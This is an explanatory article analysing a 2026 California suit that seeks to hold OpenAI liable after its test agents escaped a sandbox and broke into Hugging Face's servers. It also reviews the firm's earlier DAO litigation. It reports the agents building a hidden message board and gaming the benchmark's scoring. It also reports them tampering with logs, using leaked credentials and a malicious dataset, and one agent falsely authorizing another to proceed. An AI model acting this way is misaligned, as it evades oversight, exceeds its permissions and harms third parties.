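Burns dismissed the claims against two of the founders' companies because the plaintiffs had not alleged that either one held tokens or helped run the DAO. He also dismissed the claims against Bean, who had too little connection with California for its courts to have jurisdiction over him. The remaining defendants were Kistner, the investment companies Hashed and AGE, the DAO, and its successor.

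Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* says the decision was reportedly the first in which a court seriously considered a DAO's status under state law. The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, the federal counterpart of a demurrer, so it did not settle any of the facts. Gerstein Harrow describes the victory as the judge letting the case proceed. It is unclear whether the victims recovered any money.

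Meanwhile, the CFTC was pursuing Ooki DAO, the successor to bZx, on a related theory. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, it won a default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant fails to appear. The court accepted that the CFTC had pleaded enough facts to show that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association under California law. The ruling supports Gerstein Harrow's view that a DAO can be sued, but no one had argued the opposing case through to judgment.

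### The investors in Lido

The firm next used the partnership theory against some of the largest investors in crypto. Its client, Andrew Samuels, sued in December 2023, saying he had lost money on Lido DAO tokens he bought on an exchange. Gerstein Harrow's *Amended Complaint* (2024) named Lido DAO as a general partnership, along with four investment firms, including Paradigm and AH Capital Management, better known as Andreessen Horowitz. It mainly claimed that Lido had sold securities without the registration federal law requires, and that its partners were liable to the buyers.

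Dolphin, a company arguing on Lido's side, told the court that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management." Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this in November 2024, holding that the actions Samuels described were "the actions of an entity run by people," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). The investors argued only that Lido was not a general partnership, and Chhabria let the claims against some of them continue.

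Of the firm's earlier cases, the Lido case is the closest to the September suit, because a defendant pointed to the autonomy of its software. But Lido's software follows fixed rules, and the dispute was about which people made up the organization behind it. Nobody doubts who runs OpenAI. LASST has to show that the company is responsible for what its agents did after they escaped a test, and partnership law doesn't help with that.

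The Lido ruling alarmed the industry. In The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions*, Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, warned that "even posting in a forum" could now make someone liable for what other members of a DAO did. His firm was a defendant. The headline overstates the ruling, which did not find anyone liable. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, raised a similar concern that people who buy tokens later could become responsible for debts from before they joined. It added that DAOs could solve the problem by registering as a company, and that Samuels's case might still fail.

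Chhabria's treatment of the investors suggests that Jennings's fear was exaggerated, at least for passive holders. Winston & Strawn's *DAOs Watch Out* (2024) quotes his comments on an investor that had joined others in buying 30 million Lido tokens. Samuels had not alleged that this investor took part in governing Lido or had said it would. Burns had gone further in the bZx case, writing that anyone holding a token was a partner. If that is right, somebody with a few dollars' worth of tokens and no interest in voting could owe millions. The two approaches are hard to reconcile on this point, and Chhabria's seems more sensible, since managing the business is central to partnership.

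### Twelve dollars in PoolTogether

The earliest of the three suits failed because of its plaintiff. Judge Frederic Block wrote in *Kent v. PoolTogether* that the PoolTogether protocol took people's cryptocurrency, lent it out, and gave most of the interest to contributors chosen at random. Everyone else could take back what they had put in. Enthusiasts called it a "no-loss lottery." It had received about $122 million in contributions and paid about $4.3 million in prizes.

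Joseph Kent, a former staffer for Senator Elizabeth Warren according to Blockworks' *PoolTogether class action case dismissed, for now*, put $10 into PoolTogether on 21 October 2021. He got ten tickets for a $778 prize, with odds of 1 in 2,303, and paid the Ethereum network a $265.60 fee to process the transaction. He sued eight days later, according to the docket in Justia's *Kent v. PoolTogether Inc. et al* (2021). In January 2022, with the case under way, he put in another $2 through an app whose maker was also a defendant. In all, he put in $12 and paid about $368 in fees.

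In his complaint, Kent said he was "gravely concerned" that crypto was speeding up climate change and helping people to evade financial regulation and cheat consumers. But his legal claim rested on a New York statute that lets anyone who buys a ticket in an illegal lottery sue for double the price. He sued on behalf of thousands of contributors as well as himself, and the defendants could have owed around $244 million if the class had covered all of the contributions. The defendants included PoolTogether's co-founder Leighton Cusack, his company, and investors who had paid $5.95 million for tokens that gave them a say in running the protocol.

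In June 2023, Block dismissed the case for lack of standing, without deciding whether PoolTogether was a lottery or who would be liable if it was. He called the questions about liability "thorny and unanswered" and thought New York's highest court should probably resolve them. Federal courts can hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which under Article III of the US Constitution requires a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and that a ruling would probably remedy.

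Kent's lawyers argued that his injury was the interest his money would otherwise have earned. Block acknowledged that several appeals courts treat the lost use of money as a real injury, but he found that the defendants had not caused this one. PoolTogether had offered Kent lottery tickets, not interest, and he could have lent his money elsewhere or kept it. He could also withdraw his $12 at any time. The network fees were much larger, but Ethereum had charged those, and Kent did not rely on them.

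The remedy also did not match the injury. Kent said his injury was lost interest, but under the lottery statute he would have recovered twice his contributions.

Kent had precedent for suing over a transaction he had entered on purpose. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over housing discrimination although she had asked about apartments only to test whether the landlord was breaking the law. In 2022 it let Senator Ted Cruz's campaign challenge a limit on loan repayments that the campaign had deliberately triggered. Block accepted that plaintiffs may seek out an injury, but they must actually suffer one. The woman in *Havens* had received false information, which the law gave her a right to object to, and Cruz's campaign faced real penalties. Kent had lost only the interest, which Block considered "a problem of his own making."

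Kent's suit and the bZx case faced the same three-part test for standing. The bZx users had lost $1.7 million to a thief. Hashed and AGE also challenged standing, but Burns easily traced the users' losses to a partnership that allegedly included the two companies. A novel theory of who was responsible could survive in federal court when the client had plainly lost money. Kent's case ended before any judge considered the theory.

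Block's dismissal left Kent free to sue again in a state court, where Article III does not apply. It is unclear whether he did. Axios' *Case against DeFi saving app, PoolTogether, dismissed* (2023) observed that the industry had learned nothing about how judges would view its claims to be decentralized. LASST sued OpenAI in state court, so it has to meet California's rules on standing rather than Article III's.

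### Objections to the firm's choice of parties

Opponents attacked the firm's choice of clients even when those clients had lost a lot of money. In the bZx case, the complaint said that none of the plaintiffs held "meaningful stakes" of the DAO's tokens, and the defendants read this as an admission that some held a few. If so, the firm's own theory would make those plaintiffs partners, liable for the theft along with the defendants, and poor representatives of the other victims. Burns accepted this reasoning but thought the complaint could also mean that the plaintiffs held no tokens. He left the defendants free to raise the point again if the evidence supported it.

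Hashed and AGE said the firm had sued the wrong companies. Hashed said the real investor was an unnamed South Korean individual, and AGE said it had only signed an agreement for future tokens. They threatened to seek sanctions against the plaintiffs for refusing to correct the alleged mistake. Burns noted that the companies had offered no evidence, and he allowed either side to ask for a limited investigation into whether they had ever held tokens. The firm's method had a real weakness, because it had to infer who controlled a DAO from public statements and online records, and those inferences could be wrong.

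The firm defends its crypto work by arguing that scams are bound to spread in an unregulated market. It writes that the technology has some valuable uses, which it hopes to encourage "by driving out the bad ones." This is a reasonable argument for suing bZx, whose users had lost their savings through what looked like poor security, but a weaker one for suing PoolTogether, where the firm sought double damages in federal court for a man who could have withdrawn his $12 at any time.

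## From the hack to the complaint, July to September 2026

LASST sued exactly ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. LASST would have struggled to write the same complaint in July, when outsiders knew little about what OpenAI's staff had seen before the hack. OpenAI revealed most of that in its own report on 26 August. Hugging Face had meanwhile made its own requests of OpenAI but had not sued.

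### Hugging Face's requests

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out what had happened by comparing evidence. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected any OpenAI data. Three days later, according to OpenAI's technical report, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made contact, but Hugging Face held much of the evidence, which may be why OpenAI and the California Attorney General describe the notification so differently. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before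 OpenAI realized that its models were responsible.

On 25 July, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote on X that he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to make amends, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. He wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, the full records of what they did, "so the entire research community can study what happened." He also wanted it to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build defenses against such attacks.

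OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web published *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* in late July. The article said OpenAI might refuse because full traces would show competitors how its systems behave without their safeguards, and because a payment would set a price for a kind of accident that will probably happen again. OpenAI's August account includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning and messages, but far less than Delangue had asked for.

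Delangue could not make OpenAI meet his requests without suing. In a civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a lawsuit might have got Hugging Face at least some of the traces. Suing was a less obvious way to get computing power for other people, and that request may have had a second purpose. The day after Delangue posted it, Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open AI models for cyber defense, whose founding members included Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

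Delangue called the hack "the first autonomous agent cyberattack." Some security researchers blamed human error instead, because OpenAI had apparently failed to isolate its test properly. The Next Web argued that the choice between these descriptions determines what OpenAI owes. If an AI escaped by itself, the whole industry needs new defenses, and OpenAI might reasonably help pay for them. But if an engineer set up the sandbox badly, the mistake was OpenAI's alone, and it owes an apology.

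That reasoning may be right for a voluntary fund, but it is strange when applied to a lawsuit, because a company that hurts someone through an avoidable mistake usually owes more than an apology. LASST's case depends on decisions people at OpenAI made, so the description that weakened Delangue's request for computing power helps LASST.

### The attorneys general

State officials also wrote to OpenAI before LASST sued. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists 15 states whose attorneys general signed a joint letter, including Pennsylvania, Alabama, Florida and Texas. The attorneys general asserted that OpenAI might have broken state and federal laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

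The letter demanded that OpenAI preserve all documents, data and communications that might be relevant, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct from retaliation, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the hack until it could show that the tests were safe. On 20 July, OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym from running, so the demand to stop testing was mainly about when it could start again. The demand to preserve records was more useful to anyone thinking of suing, since much of the evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew is in the company's internal messages and logs.

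In its announcement, Pennsylvania said OpenAI had "released an experimental artificial intelligence model" in July. That is wrong, or at least badly put, because OpenAI never meant to release the prototype that did most of the hacking. Consumer protection law is therefore a slightly awkward fit, since no consumer was using the prototype when it broke into Hugging Face.

Neither California nor Delaware signed, although their attorneys general had negotiated the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring the previous October and met regularly with its executives. California later sued on its own.

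Alabama's attorney general went further than the joint letter, opening an investigation in August and subpoenaing OpenAI over the hack, according to headlines from Reuters and The Verge collected in PULSE's *Attacked by A.I. Agents, This Start-Up Embarked on a Crusade* (2026). OpenAI could have ignored the coalition's letter and faced some bad publicity, but a court can enforce a subpoena.

### The two reports of 26 August

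OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the hack the same day METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). LASST relied heavily on both documents.

Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist conducted the outside investigation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

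The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), roughly 700 of them directly attacked Hugging Face, though people had previously assumed that only one or two had.

OpenAI asked for the analysis, hosted the investigators and could redact their report. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The bigger limitation is that the analysis leaves out May, when the agents first got out of bounds. Fortune reported that OpenAI restricted the analysis to 7 to 13 July, although the investigators' own report says it covers 26 June to 13 July. Another limitation is that the investigators studied how the agents behaved,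 while LASST's most contested allegation is about what OpenAI's employees knew.

The public has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI for that. The company had some reason to present its staff's conduct favorably, but this also makes its admissions more convincing. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." In the summary it published the same day, it wrote "should have" instead. LASST would much rather quote the summary, because by writing "should," OpenAI concedes that the response fell short of its own expectations.

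### Why LASST sued

Whitmer explained the decision to WIRED, in remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny. He said Hugging Face was "the obvious potential plaintiff" but was not taking action, and he thought there were "structural reasons" for that.

The quoted remarks do not specify those reasons, but some are easy to guess. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face, and the two companies had investigated the hack together. Hugging Face had also agreed in early September to sell itself to Nvidia, and a company being sold rarely wants a new lawsuit against one of the largest businesses in its industry. Hugging Face also depends on developers putting their models on its website. None of this proves why Delangue held back, and he may simply have thought cooperation would get him more.

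A lawsuit by Hugging Face might not have given Whitmer what he wanted. He told Lotz that he wanted there to be "legal mechanisms that tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company. Hugging Face could have settled for money or computing power and agreed to keep the evidence confidential, without any court deciding who is responsible when an AI agent breaks the law. A company with its own business to protect has little reason to pay for a lawsuit to pursue Whitmer's public aim.

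LASST filed the suit less than five weeks after the August reports. CNBC, as cited by Constantin, reported that it appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

### The complaint's account of the hack

LASST is the plaintiff and represents itself alongside Gerstein Harrow. It is an advocacy group, and its claimed injury is the staff time it diverted to the hack, whereas Gerstein Harrow's earlier clients had put their own money into the crypto businesses they sued. The defendants are the company that runs the tests and the nonprofit that controls it.

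LASST takes most of its facts from OpenAI's account and rearranges them to emphasize how early the trouble began. The table lists the main allegations, as Bot Mutiny and Constantin describe them, with the source that supports each one.

| Date in 2026 | What LASST alleges | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents had turned an internal software tool into a covert message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | OpenAI |
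| 26 June | Agents took administrator control of the tool | OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI took the compromised tool offline | OpenAI |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests, and agents quickly built a new message board | OpenAI |
| 10 and 11 July | Agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get confidential information out of Hugging Face's servers | OpenAI |
| 11 and 12 July | Agents went from one part of one system to high-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours | OpenAI |
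| July | About 1,200 agents used the hidden channel, and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood |
| Before and during the hack | OpenAI's employees or officers caused the break-in knowingly or in willful blindness | LASST's inference |

OpenAI would find it hard to dispute the first six rows, because it published the same facts. Its report is in some ways more damaging to it than the complaint. OpenAI found that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of its code, and used Hugging Face's credentials to get around its network protections.

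The agent count comes from a different source but also seems fairly hard to dispute. The investigators had access to OpenAI's records, and OpenAI worked with them. OpenAI might dispute what counts as taking part in an attack, since an agent that read a stolen file did less than one that broke into a server. But the suit would be much the same if the number were 70.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarizes LASST's claim that OpenAI failed to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew "were running amok without proper safeguards."

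Most of the dates in the table are when agents did something, not when anybody at OpenAI found out. An agent's first use of the message board on 12 May, for example, is evidence of what OpenAI's systems allowed, but it is evidence of what the staff knew only if someone was watching.

OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions before the break-in when someone noticed the agents' activity. Two were the sighting of the message board in late May and the July outage, after which responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the tool. The other was on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the message board and moving through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

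The June alert is probably the most damaging of the three, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) featured it prominently. By then, people responsible for security knew that the agents were communicating without permission and using this to get around the network. They let the test run for another week, until the agents' activity brought the tool down.

OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board. That can be true even if more junior responders had identified it eight days earlier. In that case, OpenAI would have been bad at passing on warnings, which the company more or less admits. But LASST's allegation covers "employees or officers," so it does not depend only on what the leaders knew.

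OpenAI also has a reasonable reply to the suggestion that it looked away. On 5 and 6 July, it withdrew a shared credential that agents had used, blocked the flaw they had exploited, restricted what they could ask the tool to do, and reported the flaw to the tool's maker. These steps make it unlikely that OpenAI was trying to ignore the problem. But it treated the episode as a security flaw to be fixed, when the agents' persistence was at least as important. It cleared the message board only as a side effect of rebuilding the tool. By 8 July, one day after the tests resumed, agents had used new methods to get internet access and a new message board.

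Even if OpenAI knew that its agents had escaped a test, it may not have known that they were breaking into another company. OpenAI says it first found evidence of a link to Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. LASST can plausibly say that OpenAI knew its agents were ignoring their limits and restarted the tests anyway, but the published facts do not support the much bigger claim that OpenAI knew about the break-in while it was happening. LASST's more realistic argument is willful blindness, which roughly means suspecting something and deliberately avoiding confirmation.

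Some events in May could narrow that gap. On 13 May, an agent used a Hugging Face credential left exposed online to look for a file. On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed credentials, used them to create a repository on Hugging Face, and set up a small application there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the second episode to the July hack, and the agents were doing unrelated work. Still, agents were using other people's Hugging Face accounts almost two months before the break-in. If anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, LASST would have much better evidence that the company could have foreseen the danger. The internal messages that the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve might show whether anyone did.

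### What the agents wrote

LASST also uses the agents' own words. Citing the METR report, it alleges that some agents recognized in their reasoning that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical" but made no attempt to alert a person. It also quotes OpenAI's August summary, in which an agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking."

In OpenAI's summary, that last quotation comes from one of the agents that did not go ahead, and its next sentence is "We should not." The quotation shows that an OpenAI model could recognize the attack for what it was, but it is poor evidence about the state of mind of the agents that went ahead.

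Another example in the same summary would have served LASST better. An agent that was planning to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system correctly reasoned that its assignment did not cover an outside company, and paused. A second agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization, although the second had no authority to give it, and carried on.

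Even this does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew what was happening. The agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records, but the company's software for monitoring such reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on these tests.

### The missing safeguards

LASST's case rests partly on what OpenAI knew. Lotz reported that LASST also blames OpenAI's decisions to turn off the agents' cyber safeguards and to give them tasks that they could not solve as intended.

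OpenAI's defense of the first decision is partly sensible, because a test of a model's maximum capabilities would be of little use if the model refused the tasks. OpenAI later found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software made a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, but using them could also have changed the test's result.

This is a much weaker explanation for the lack of monitoring. Software that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person does not make the agent worse at hacking, and OpenAI was already using it on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for tests of models this capable, which suggests that it was practical all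 along.

The allegation about the tasks needs qualifying. They included some that no OpenAI model had solved before the hack, but an unsolved task may still be solvable, and a test that a model can complete in full reveals little about the limits of its ability. The better criticism is that OpenAI gave the agents no good way to stop. It trained the prototype to be persistent, and it now says it is teaching its models to report broken or impossible tasks and give up safely.

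LASST also calls OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" an unfair business practice. It alludes to an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organizations to make cyber defense an immediate priority. LASST implies that OpenAI was telling other organizations to spend more on protection from the sort of attack its own agents had carried out.

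LASST also describes incidents that came to light after July, including a May attack on the software distribution service RubyGems and intrusions into Australian government websites. It uses them to argue that OpenAI's agents will probably break out again unless a court intervenes. The RubyGems attack happened before the Hugging Face hack but, like the leaked credentials, it is relevant to OpenAI's knowledge only if someone at the company knew about it before July.

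### OpenAI's response to the suit

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told WIRED that the hack was "a serious incident" and that the company had taken "a series of actions in response," but he called the suit "completely without merit." He did not say which part of LASST's case OpenAI considered wrong.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also cut off internet access from the affected research systems and paused part of the training of its newest models while it improved security. Under a new rule, staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule might well have stopped the June test, but only if someone had classified the alert as one of the most serious.

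These changes help OpenAI argue that it has dealt with the problem and that a court order is unnecessary. They also make the earlier arrangements look worse. OpenAI had already written in August that the incident "should never have occurred," so it is unlikely to claim that it ran the tests faultlessly.

OpenAI's August account suggests a different defense, that the models acted autonomously. OpenAI describes the hack as a warning that AI agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed," and its technical report calls the models' actions unintended. Both descriptions fit the published evidence. LASST anticipated that OpenAI might use this defense, and cited California's new ban on it in the complaint.

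## How the claim against OpenAI is built from three California laws

LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law," according to Law360. Its argument combines three statutes because none is enough alone. The Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), the state's hacking law, covers the sort of thing the agents did to Hugging Face but gives LASST no right to sue. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) lets private plaintiffs sue businesses for breaking other laws. Civil Code section 1714.46 stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm by itself.

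OpenAI has publicly said only that the suit has no merit. The specific defenses discussed here are therefore inferred from the statutes, and its lawyers may choose others.

### How the Unfair Competition Law borrows other laws

The UCL forbids "any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice." A practice violates the UCL if it is any one of the three. LASST relies on the "unlawful" and "unfair" grounds.

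In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the California Supreme Court explained that the UCL "borrows" violations of other laws and makes them "independently actionable." A plaintiff can therefore win a UCL claim by proving that a business broke another law, including a criminal one.

The other law behind a UCL claim does not have to give private plaintiffs a right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a company set up to fight underage smoking sued a supermarket chain for selling cigarettes to minors. The Penal Code left enforcement of the ban on such sales to public officials, but the court let the company enforce it through the UCL. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the court let customers sue over a breach of federal banking rules even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under those rules. A defendant can block such a claim only if a law actually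 forbids the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

LASST's suit closely resembles *Stop Youth Addiction*, in which an advocacy group also used the Penal Code against a large business. The big difference is that in 2004 California voters began requiring private UCL plaintiffs to have lost money or property themselves.

Applying a hacking law to a hack is a much more conventional use of the UCL than some other plaintiffs have tried against OpenAI. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, described a suit alleging that OpenAI's product effectively practices psychotherapy without a license, and called the claim "unconventional."

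### What the hacking law forbids

CDAFA is section 502 of the Penal Code. The text in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 502* (2024) lists 14 offenses. As Bot Mutiny describes the complaint, LASST accuses OpenAI of three kinds of conduct, which match these paragraphs of subdivision (c):

- paragraph 7: knowingly and without permission accessing a computer system, or causing access to it
- paragraph 2: knowingly accessing a system and taking, copying or using its data without permission
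- paragraph 8: knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant"

The statute defines access broadly enough to include giving instructions to a computer or merely communicating with its memory, which the agents did at Hugging Face. They also had no permission, since finding a leaked password does not entitle anyone to use it.

The contaminant allegation is more debatable. A contaminant is a set of computer instructions designed, for example, to damage, record or transmit information without its owner's permission. The statute gives viruses and worms as examples. LASST points to the malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose credentials. OpenAI could reply that a dataset is information, not instructions, although a dataset that makes a server disclose credentials probably works by giving the server instructions. LASST does not need to win this point, because a breach of any one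 paragraph would make the practice unlawful.

Paragraph 7 suits LASST best because it covers someone who *causes* access, so LASST does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI typed a command. Subdivision (j) may help too. It treats a person who causes access from one jurisdiction to a computer in another "by any means" as having "personally accessed" the computer in both. The subdivision is presumably meant mainly to stop hackers from escaping the law by working across state lines, and it applies to actions "under this section," which a UCL suit arguably is not. Still, it suggests that legislators saw little difference between breaking into a computer and causing the break-in.

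Only an owner or lessee of the computer or data who suffers damage or loss can sue under CDAFA itself, so LASST has to sue through the UCL. Hugging Face could sue under CDAFA for compensation, an injunction and lawyers' fees, and for punitive damages if it proved a willful violation with oppression, fraud or malice. It has three years from the break-in or from discovering the damage, whichever is later, so it can still sue until at least July 2029.

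OpenAI could argue that the Legislature meant only victims to bring civil suits over hacking, but this argument seems weak after *Stop Youth Addiction* and *Rose*. Victims' right to sue is also "in addition to any other civil remedy available," so legislators did not intend it to be the only remedy.

OpenAI could also invoke an exemption for acts that are reasonably necessary to a person's work. In *Chrisman v. City of Los Angeles* (2007), a California appeals court held that a police officer who looked people up in a police database for personal reasons had committed misconduct but had not broken the hacking law. But that officer had permission to use the database, which was his own employer's. OpenAI, which says it never intended the break-in, would have to explain why anyone's job required breaking into another company.

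### Why the federal hacking law fits less well

The UCL can also borrow federal laws, so LASST could have tried the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US hacking statute. Three days after OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, Zick (2026) wrote in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* that the CFAA would be difficult to apply because it requires intent, and "no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face." Zick, a lawyer at the firm Foley Hoag, thought negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, might fit better, given how OpenAI had set up the test.

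CDAFA requires knowledge, which is somewhat easier to prove than intent. A factory owner may know that dumping waste upstream of a village will poison its water without wanting it to. CDAFA also lacks the CFAA's bar on private suits for negligent software design. But if nobody at OpenAI knew of the break-in, much of Zick's objection also applies to CDAFA.

### The ban on blaming the AI

Section 1714.46 took effect on 1 January 2026, about six months before the hack. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff" may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." OpenAI built and ran the agents, so it is the kind of defendant the Legislature meant to cover.

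Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the law as AB 316 in January 2025. In her statement when the governor signed it that October, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she mentioned cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves. The bill's sponsors were also mainly concerned with children and social media. The text covers civil suits generally and is not limited to those subjects.

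The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for senators before they voted, gives a Canadian example of the defense. An Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he asked for the money, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal rejected this argument and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars. The analysis found no case in which such a defense had succeeded, so AB 316 was a precaution.

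As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applied to defendants that "developed or used" AI. Legislators later added defendants that modified it. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the bill's aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. They wanted defendants to remain free to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

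The Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify this. The final law expressly lets defendants present all three kinds of evidence, along with any other affirmative defense (a reason the defendant is not liable even if the plaintiff's basic case is true). The Assembly, which had passed an earlier version by 70 votes to 1, approved the amended bill by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

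Under these exceptions, OpenAI could try to show that the hack was unforeseeable, although the California Attorney General alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. OpenAI could also blame others, such as the maker of the software through which the agents escaped. But courts mostly use shared fault to divide damages, and Constantin reports that LASST is not seeking any.

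Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted," which seems right. It stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents are to blame instead of the company, but LASST still has to prove the rest of its case.

### The elements and the alleged facts

The table lists what LASST must prove under its hacking theory and the facts it relies on. No court has ruled on any of these points, so the assessments are legal analysis.

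| What LASST must show | Facts it relies on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A business act or practice | OpenAI was testing models that it develops as a business | Strong |
| Access to a computer | Agents gained high-level control of Hugging Face's servers | Strong |
| Taking or using data | Agents obtained confidential information and credentials | Strong |
| A computer contaminant | Agents uploaded a malicious dataset | Arguable, but not essential |
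| No permission | Agents used leaked credentials and security flaws | Strong |
| OpenAI caused the access | OpenAI built the agents, set their tasks and left the filters off | Fairly strong, with help from section 1714.46 |
| OpenAI acted knowingly | Staff saw warning signs, and the company resumed the tests | Weak on actual knowledge, better on willful blindness |
| Harm to the plaintiff, for section 1714.46 to apply | LASST diverted dozens of hours of staff time | Uncertain |

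OpenAI's own reports support most of the rows marked strong. The case is therefore likely to depend on what OpenAI knew.

### Whether the agents' knowledge counts as OpenAI's

Besides its allegation about OpenAI's employees and officers, LASST alleges that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, according to Lotz. LASST's case would be much easier if the agents' knowledge counted as the company's, because some agents wrote that the plan was hacking.

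If OpenAI's AI agents were people, their knowledge would count as OpenAI's. Under California Civil Code section 2332, a principal generally has notice of whatever its agent knows and ought to pass on. But the section uses "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who represents another person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that computer programs cannot be agents and treats them as instruments of the people who use them. OpenAI may be responsible for what its AI agents do, but on this view they have no knowledge to pass on.

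*Mobley v. Workday*, the hiring case that LASST has cited as relevant to AI agents, does not quite solve this problem because the alleged agent was a company, not its software. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a job applicant argue that Workday was the agent of employers who used its screening software. Lin warned that treating software's decisions differently from people's could gut anti-discrimination law. LASST could make the same argument about hacking law, since a company might otherwise escape liability by leaving the decision to hack to its AI.

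Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). To decide what a trader had known when its program made trades at absurdly favorable prices, the court looked at what the programmer knew and expected. The ruling does not bind a California court, and that program followed fixed rules, whereas OpenAI's agents improvised. But the approach makes sense for OpenAI too, and it would shift attention from the agents' reasoning to what staff expected when they set up and restarted the tests.

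### What OpenAI's staff would have to have known

The Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, whether or not the person knows the act is illegal, so OpenAI could not excuse itself by saying its staff thought the tests were lawful. FindLaw notes, however, that a prosecutor may find the offense harder to prove if the defendant acted by accident, and the same problem arises in a civil suit based on the same words.

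The claim depends heavily on how specific OpenAI's knowledge must be. CDAFA protects "any computer," so LASST can argue that OpenAI only had to know that its agents were breaking into outsiders' computers, not that Hugging Face was one of the victims. This is a reasonable reading, since a burglar can know he is breaking into a house without knowing whose it is.

The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw before the hack do not clearly establish even this. Someone could have known that the agents were online and had taken over the tool without knowing that they were breaking into another organization's computers, because most websites allow visitors and the tool belonged to OpenAI.

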